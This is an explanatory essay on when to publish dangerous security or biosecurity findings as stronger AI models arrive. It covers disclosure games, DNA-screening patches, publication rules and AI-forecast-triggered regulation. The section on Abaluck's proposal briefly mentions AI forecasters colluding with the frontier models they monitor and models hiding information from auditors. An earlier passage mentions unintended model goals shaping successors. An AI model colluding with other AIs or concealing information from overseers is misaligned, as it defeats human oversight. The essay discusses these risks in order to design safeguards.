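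Nobody has measured how likely each action is to succeed in a given week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate it. They asked it to play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and gave it test results and safety documents for five models. The average estimated chance of building an attack in a given week was 4% with GPT-4o, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. For writing a patch, it was 9%, 24% and 31%.

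These rates show why equal access can hurt the defender. An action with a weekly success chance of p takes 1/p weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw:

| Model that both sides have | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |

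Both sides get faster, but the attacker gains more, partly because the models' ability to build attacks improved most between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch takes 10 weeks on average and the attack takes 12, so the defender is now ahead. The best window is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two, since the defender can work on only one at a time. With two flaws and the 24-week window, attack frequency falls from 0.34 to about 0.27 and the defender's welfare improves by 3.48.

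The finding that defenders should get a head start is more convincing than the number of weeks. The cost of delay, c, has no basis in data. The researchers tried many values and chose one from the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, and a higher c gives a shorter window. When they varied the success rates at random within the spread of the five estimates, a head start for the defender was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. But the five estimates came from one AI model playing five roles, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. The game also leaves out rival developers, one of whom might release an equally good model in week three.

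For comparison, Anthropic's partners had at least a nine-week head start with Mythos Preview, and the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 came out during that time.

### What carries over to a paper

The game is about releasing AI models. An author doesn't control who has access to a model, but she can save one side or both the work of finding the flaw. We can use the same success rates to estimate roughly how much difference that makes. This table assumes that defenders have Mythos Preview throughout.

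| What the author does | Defenders ship a patch | Attackers with Opus 4.6 are ready | Attackers with Mythos Preview are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Publishes at once | 6.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Warns defenders | 6.9 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Warns defenders and supplies a patch | 3.7 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

The rates are an AI's guesses and the times are averages, so the larger differences are informative but a lead of a few days is not. A private warning gives defenders a lead of almost five weeks while attackers have only the older model, and practically no lead once attackers have the new one. Supplying a patch that still needs testing restores a lead of more than three weeks. An author can't control when attackers get a better model, but she can often write a patch or have a model draft one. Anthropic already sends a suggested patch with its reports where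 it can.

A test of the game's inputs supports the same conclusion. When Landolt and colleagues varied all five success rates, the attacker's success depended most on the defender's speed at testing and writing patches, and least on the attacker's speed at working backwards from a patch. This is compatible with Project Zero's worry about patches, because an attacker in the game who is slow at reading patches can still find the flaw independently.

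The paper's most useful lesson for an author is that who learns of a flaw first can matter more than when it is published. If defenders and attackers learn of it on the same day, attackers have fewer steps left than defenders, whatever the date. This lesson applies only if defenders can produce a patch.

### Findings with no quick fix

An author who withholds a paper can still change her mind next year, which she can't do once it is published. This is the best argument for withholding a result that nobody can defend against, such as a way to make a virus more dangerous when no vaccine exists. Warning defenders first gains little if they can't act on the warning, and each person told could leak the result.

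Secrecy has drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check the result or develop a defence against a danger they haven't heard of. Sometimes a defence does turn out to exist, as a group led from Microsoft found in biology in 2023. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins such as ricin, and that the screening software often missed them. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, all on computers.

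The researchers copied a practice from computer security. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute patches for the screening software. They delayed public disclosure until the patches were in wide use. Microsoft dates the first public paper to December 2024. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

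*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it left out too much detail for anyone to reproduce the work, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). The group then arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access have to say who they are and how they will use the material, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant it. More dangerous material is in more restricted tiers, and IBBIS can release it once the risk has passed. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal.

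The case succeeded partly because the defence was unusually easy to distribute. Fairly few companies make DNA to order, and they could update their software without asking the public to do anything. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this makes the finding more like a browser flaw than a new virus. Before concluding that no defence exists, an author with a biological result should therefore check whether a few organisations could block its misuse.

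The patches are also imperfect and may not last. WBHM notes that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the variants. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools against a more determined attempt to evade them. Two performed well without changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. But the researchers expect this type of screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve, and no replacement is ready. They again left the sensitive data with IBBIS.

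### When holding back can backfire

Withholding something from the public doesn't always stop its use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, makes this point about AI models. A developer might keep a new model from the public while its staff use it to build the next one. If the model has goals that its makers didn't intend, those goals may shape its successor before outsiders can study either. A small group inside the company could also use the model to gain power before outsiders can study it. The delay also leaves governments and independent researchers preparing for weaker AI than already exists, and makes the eventual release a larger jump.

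The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down its own use and development. It accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that perhaps the greatest downside of public release is that it speeds up rivals' AI research, because rivals can use the model in their own work or train on its answers. The essay is tentative about how the benefits and harms compare, and it offers no measurements.

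This can be reconciled with the head start in *The Oracle's Gambit* because the two works are about different harms. The game covers attacks on software over 48 weeks, while the essay is mainly about who or what controls AI over several years. The essay also expresses doubt that a limited release to selected partners brings most of the benefits of a public one. A developer could reasonably give defenders a head start of a few weeks and still agree that a gap of a year would be dangerous.

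The argument is weak against an independent researcher who leaves a paper unpublished, because nobody continues to use the result. It is stronger against a company that withholds a training method but uses it in its own models. The method then affects outsiders who cannot study it, and the company may describe a commercial decision as caution. Someone judging such a decision should ask whether the company is still using the result.

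### Whether forecasts are too poor to count

There is a good case for leaving forecasts of model releases out of the decision. Metaculus medians for GPT-6 were six to nine months too late, a large error when a browser maker can often patch a flaw in weeks. Current models can also do much of what authors fear from the next one. Project Zero assumes that attackers can use a patch at once, and its deadlines for 2027 and 2028 don't depend on any model's release.

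For many findings, the date of the next big improvement wouldn't change the choice even if the author knew it exactly.

| Finding | Much stronger model in 3 months | Much stronger model in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that attackers are already using | Warn, then publish within about a week | The same |
| A browser flaw that the maker can patch in weeks | Warn first | The same |
| A way to make a dangerous virus, with little scientific value | Withhold | The same |
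| A chip weakness that takes a year to remove | Warn first, and press for a stopgap now | Warn first, and work mainly on the permanent fix |
| A finding with no fix and large benefits | Could go either way | Could go either way |

The sceptics are right about the first three rows. In the fourth, the author warns the chip makers whichever date applies, but the date affects what they should work on. A stopgap that slows every computer down may be worth having only if attackers will be able to exploit the weakness before the permanent fix is ready.

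A forecast matters less in the last row than one would expect, because a closer model has two effects that partly cancel. Others will rediscover the finding sooner, which weakens the case for withholding it, but misuse also becomes easier, which strengthens that case. In the earlier exposure example, withholding a finding with no fix prevented about 40% less exposure when the model was three months away than when it was nine. If each month of exposure after the model arrives does five times as much harm as a month before, the difference shrinks to about 10%, which is probably less than the error in any estimate of the paper's benefits.

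But an author who ignores forecasts is still making one. If she keeps a flaw secret for a year because today's models can't find it, she is predicting that no better model will come out in that year, which is almost certainly wrong at the current pace of releases. The poor record of forecasts for GPT-5 and GPT-6 doesn't justify ignoring forecasts, because she needs to know only whether attackers will get a much better model, whatever its name, before the defence is ready.

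It is often easier to judge whether a much better model will arrive before a fix is in place than to predict the model's release date. If a patch takes three weeks, a large change in what attackers can do is possible but unlikely in that time. If a fix takes two years, the researcher should assume that several better models will arrive first. A forecast is most useful for defences that take between a few months and a year, such as replacing equipment in a power station or changing a technical standard, because the model could plausibly arrive before or after the fix.

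## Writing a publication rule that does not rest on one forecast date

An author whose fix will take several months often can't tell whether a stronger model will arrive before the fix is ready. She can still decide in advance what to do in either case by writing down the conditions under which she will publish. She then only has to check whether a condition holds today, which is easier than predicting when it will.

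### Dates, events and time limits

The simplest rule is for the author to announce when the paper will appear, which gives everyone until then to prepare. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, calls this timed release. Project Zero's deadlines for software vendors work roughly this way. Nobody has to judge whether a condition holds, but the author has to choose the date at the start, when she knows least about the fix and the next model.

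A researcher can tie publication to an event instead of a date, such as a fix being finished or another group getting close to publishing similar work. The rule then adapts if a model comes early or late. But the event may never happen. If two teams have the same finding and each waits for the other to publish, neither will publish.

A time limit solves that problem. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes such a rule for AI companies, called responsive release. Researchers write up a risky finding, record the date, and store the paper in an encrypted private archive with a statement of why they are withholding it. They publish once another team publishes something sufficiently similar, and may publish after a set period even if nobody has.

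Recording the date protects the researchers' claim to the discovery. Robert Hooke did this by first publishing his law of springs as an anagram. An author today can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but that anyone can later check against her file. This protection is only partial if, as Wasil and colleagues expect, two papers that appear one after the other share the citations and press coverage.

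### One rule with the model arriving in 3 months or in 12

Suppose an author has told the defenders about a software flaw. She will publish at the earliest of four moments:

- the fix has reached most users
- she has evidence that others have the result
- a public model produces the result in a test
- 180 days have passed

The fix might reach most users in five months or in eight, and a new model that can produce the result might become public in three months or in twelve. No evidence turns up that others have the result. The table uses the made-up rates from the earlier exposure example, where attackers find the flaw at a rate of 1% a month with today's models and 20% a month with the new one. Exposure ends when most users have the fix.

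| Fix reaches most users | Model is public | She publishes on | Expected exposure | Exposure if she waits for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 5 months | after 3 months | day 90, because of the model | 2.0 months | 0.4 months |
| after 5 months | after 12 months | day 150, because of the fix | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| after 8 months | after 3 months | day 90, because of the model | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| after 8 months | after 12 months | day 180, because of the deadline | 2.2 | 0.3 |

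The model's arrival moves publication by two or three months without the author having to forecast it. But the rule is badly written, as the exposure figures show. If the model arrives in three months and the fix in five, publishing on day 90 guarantees that attackers know of the flaw for the last two months. If she had stayed quiet, they would have had a 33% chance of finding it in that time.

The condition about the model makes sense only if the model finds the flaw easily. If attackers would need about a week with the model to find the flaw, publishing on day 90 adds only about a week of exposure, and users learn of a danger they may be able to avoid, for instance by switching a feature off. The author should therefore set a threshold, such as success in half of fifty cheap attempts. If the model succeeds only once, by luck, the author could take a smaller step, such as asking the defenders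 for a temporary workaround.

The deadline also looks bad in the last row because the calculation assumes the defenders take eight months with or without it. If the deadline gets them to finish in six, expected exposure falls to 0.2 months, slightly less than if she had set no deadline and waited for a slow fix.

The rule should also define "evidence that others have the result." Shevlane and Dafoe stress that far more people can apply a finding than discover it. The existence of skilled rivals is therefore only weak evidence that someone already has the result. An attack that uses it is strong evidence and a reason to publish quickly. If a university group has the result and is keeping it quiet, the author would do better to contact the group and agree on a common rule.

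### How the rule can fail

A condition has no effect unless somebody checks whether it has been met. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, while it was still holding back the largest version. It found these conversations difficult because they involved other organisations' private systems and it was often unclear whom to ask. A lone author will learn less, but she can name a person to check and put the dates in a calendar. New models come out so often that a monthly check is probably the minimum. She should also write down beforehand what would count as the same result, since Wasil and colleagues admit that "sufficiently similar" is partly a matter of opinion.

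*The deadline keeps moving.* Each extension can seem reasonable when the fix is nearly ready. An author could allow herself one extension, with a new date and a written reason, and let someone else, such as a journal, decide on any more. Partnership on AI outlines a procedure in which the author warns reviewers that she may want a delay and, once the journal accepts the paper, asks it to publish on a specific date. She would also list the paper in a log of delayed publications that she can show to employers, so that waiting does less harm to her career.

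To check the condition about the model, the author has to give the model her problem. If the model is commercial, this could reveal her result to the company. Running an open-weight model on her own machine would keep the result private, but she would detect the new ability months late. She could instead test the commercial model on a flaw of similar difficulty that somebody else disclosed after the model's training ended. OpenAI tested Astra on recent flaws for much the same reason. She would still have to judge whether the substitute is as hard as her own problem, and stop the model from looking up the answer.

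A leak can also make a model available earlier than its developer planned. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Why the least cautious person settles the matter

These rules assume that the author controls publication. But often several people have the same finding, such as her co-authors, a second team, or strangers whose AI model has just produced it. Any of them can publish alone, and after that the others' decisions no longer matter. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions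 the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

The "unilateralist's curse" is that such groups act too often even if every member wants what is best for everyone. In the model, N people each estimate the value V of publishing. Each estimate contains an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive publishes. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person publishes is

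P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose publishing would do harm, with V = −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to 58% with five people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is reckless or selfish, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

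A stronger AI model could make this worse by increasing N. If ten strangers rediscover a finding in the month after a launch, the original author won't know who they are and so can't consult them. People who know of a dangerous result should therefore agree on a publication rule while there are still few of them, before the next model arrives.

A majority vote removes most of the problem. With five people and the same numbers, the group publishes the harmful paper only 3% of the time and an equally beneficial one (V = +1) 97% of the time. If the people deciding can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a four-person version of the model, each should publish only if they estimate the value to be at least one standard deviation of the error above zero. Each person can also imagine how the others would vote and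 follow that result.

Voting helps less when all the voters make the same mistake. If all five base their estimates on one Metaculus forecast, and that forecast puts the model's arrival eight months too late, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's estimate. When a decision depends on when a model arrives, it would help if some voters used a different forecasting method.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote might have included the many outsiders affected by the war. The second reply is harder to apply to a dangerous method, because the public can't vote on details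 it isn't allowed to see.

### What reviewers would add

A reviewer who didn't do the work has less reason to want it published, and one who sees many papers can compare their risks. Journals have tried this kind of review. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice on the risky ones. In 2025, *Science* agreed to publish the study of DNA screening while a nonprofit controlled access to the sensitive data. But by the time a journal sees a paper, several people already know the result, and any of them could post it online. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports a rise in AI-assisted submissions to two large servers for unreviewed papers in biology and medicine, which is a different problem from misuse of the findings.

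Funders can act before the work starts. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, suggests that governments and charities make grants conditional on a thorough risk assessment. Partnership on AI describes a team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project, but whose funding requires it to publish everything. A grant agreement could avoid this conflict by letting the team delay publication under a written rule.

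Governments can stop publication by law, but only within their borders. When the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, his government required him to get an export licence before publishing the paper in a US journal, as *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) recounts. He later got it. If every country decides separately, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries, and the most permissive one determines whether the research is published.

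A shared body could cover a whole field. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers could then report unflattering results without fear that the developer would shut them out. In mid-1974, American microbiologists similarly paused a whole line of research, on recombinant DNA (which combines genes from different organisms), until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. Holding the conference within a year must have made the pause easier to keep.

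One board that votes on papers is better than five separate approvals. If the employer, the funder, the journal and two agencies can each block a paper, the most pessimistic estimate determines whether it is published. With the numbers above, five separate vetoes would stop 58% of papers that would do good.

Each reviewer is another person who could leak. Wasil and colleagues suppose each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. The chance of a leak is then about 2.5% with five people, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. (Their paper gives 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks.) They suggest a small panel inside each AI company, with members from its safety, governance and security teams and a time limit of perhaps two weeks. Such a panel would be less likely to leak than a large public body, but its members might fear retaliation for blocking a paper that their managers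 want published.

An outside board would be better able to handle what Crootof calls the pretext problem, in which a company exaggerates a danger to justify secrecy that suits its business. Crootof herself proposes that companies explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons.

### Proposed norms since GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was the first prominent test of such a rule in AI. The company released four sizes of the model, in February, May, August and November 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the factors behind the May release, including the "likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others". OpenAI was therefore estimating when other groups would copy GPT-2, not when a stronger generation would arrive.

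The plan was also conditional. In August, OpenAI expected to release the largest version within a few months unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind. Neither did, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People in a Cornell survey rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the third version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case. If its rule had been to publish once it had evidence that others had the result, it could have published in August, when it already knew of replications.

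Some developers followed OpenAI's example. According to Crootof, the startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as large as the models already public. That is an event-based rule. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to release it but held back to help establish a norm. The two Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 came to the opposite view, and one person's caution cannot keep a model private when others can build it too.

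Researchers then tried to turn the case into general guidance. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate what researchers release, when, and to whom, and ask who should decide and who should pay for the process. They use a timeline instead to judge how urgently researchers should build norms and institutions. If much more dangerous AI is likely soon, that work should start now, even if today's systems don't need it, but it is less urgent if such AI is far off. A six-month forecast error would hardly affect that choice, since institutions take years to build.

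Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed with six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. In its guide for authors, the organisation asks how likely another group is to make the discovery, and how soon. Today an author can hardly answer that without also estimating when the next model will arrive. Partnership on AI also explains why coordinated disclosure is harder for AI research than for software flaws. A realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, which no company could repair if warned.

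In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, addressed that gap in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposes that Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of AI abilities that could threaten public safety or help protect it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies able to respond. The process starts when someone reports evidence of an ability, so it needs no forecast. Its value depends on how early the evidence appears. OpenAI's staff had Astra at least 27 days before launch, so a report in the first few days could have given defenders about that much notice. A defence that takes six months would have to start earlier, which would require a forecast.

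### Letting AI forecasts trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor run a set of AI forecasters that can read every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued as planned. If the risk passed a threshold, the developer would have to pause work on new frontier models until the forecast had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck argues that rules based on abilities a model has already shown may take effect too late.

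He wants the questions to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, forecasters would assume that OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 through its API before 1 June 2028, without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. They would estimate the chance that this access contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029.

GPT-5 and GPT-6 were hard to forecast mainly because the plans were secret, and inside access would remove that difficulty. Abaluck would test the forecasters on frequent events, including model releases, before anyone relied on their forecasts. If the agency published its forecast release dates, authors might get better forecasts than Metaculus can offer, though companies would probably object.

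The proposal has several weak points, most of which Abaluck acknowledges:

- The forecasters would themselves be built on frontier models, and might collude with the models they assess. He would use forecasters from different developers and keep the companies from learning which ones.
- A company, or a model acting on its own, might hide information. He suggests audits and heavy penalties, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding things.
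- A forecaster could reveal one company's secrets to another, so the agency couldn't send the material through an ordinary commercial service. The forecasters would have to run in a sealed system, a protection that an author testing her own finding rarely has.
- He sets no threshold. He says only that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action.

In June, he also wrote that proven human forecasters still beat the best models. AI forecasters have since roughly matched professionals on ordinary questions, but disasters are too rare for anyone to have a track record of predicting them. Skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to epidemics. If a pause prevents the disaster, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

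Abaluck mentions using the highest of the separate risks as the agency's headline figure. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates favors those that err upward, so the figure would tend to be too high and cause too many pauses. The agency could reduce this error by first taking the median of the forecasters' estimates for each risk.

An author who borrows the idea should tie the forecast to a step she can undo. If the chance that the model arrives before the fix rises above, say, 25%, she could ask the defenders for a temporary workaround and still publish only when the conditions in her rule are met. A false alarm would then waste some engineering time, whereas if the forecast had triggered publication, she couldn't take the paper back.
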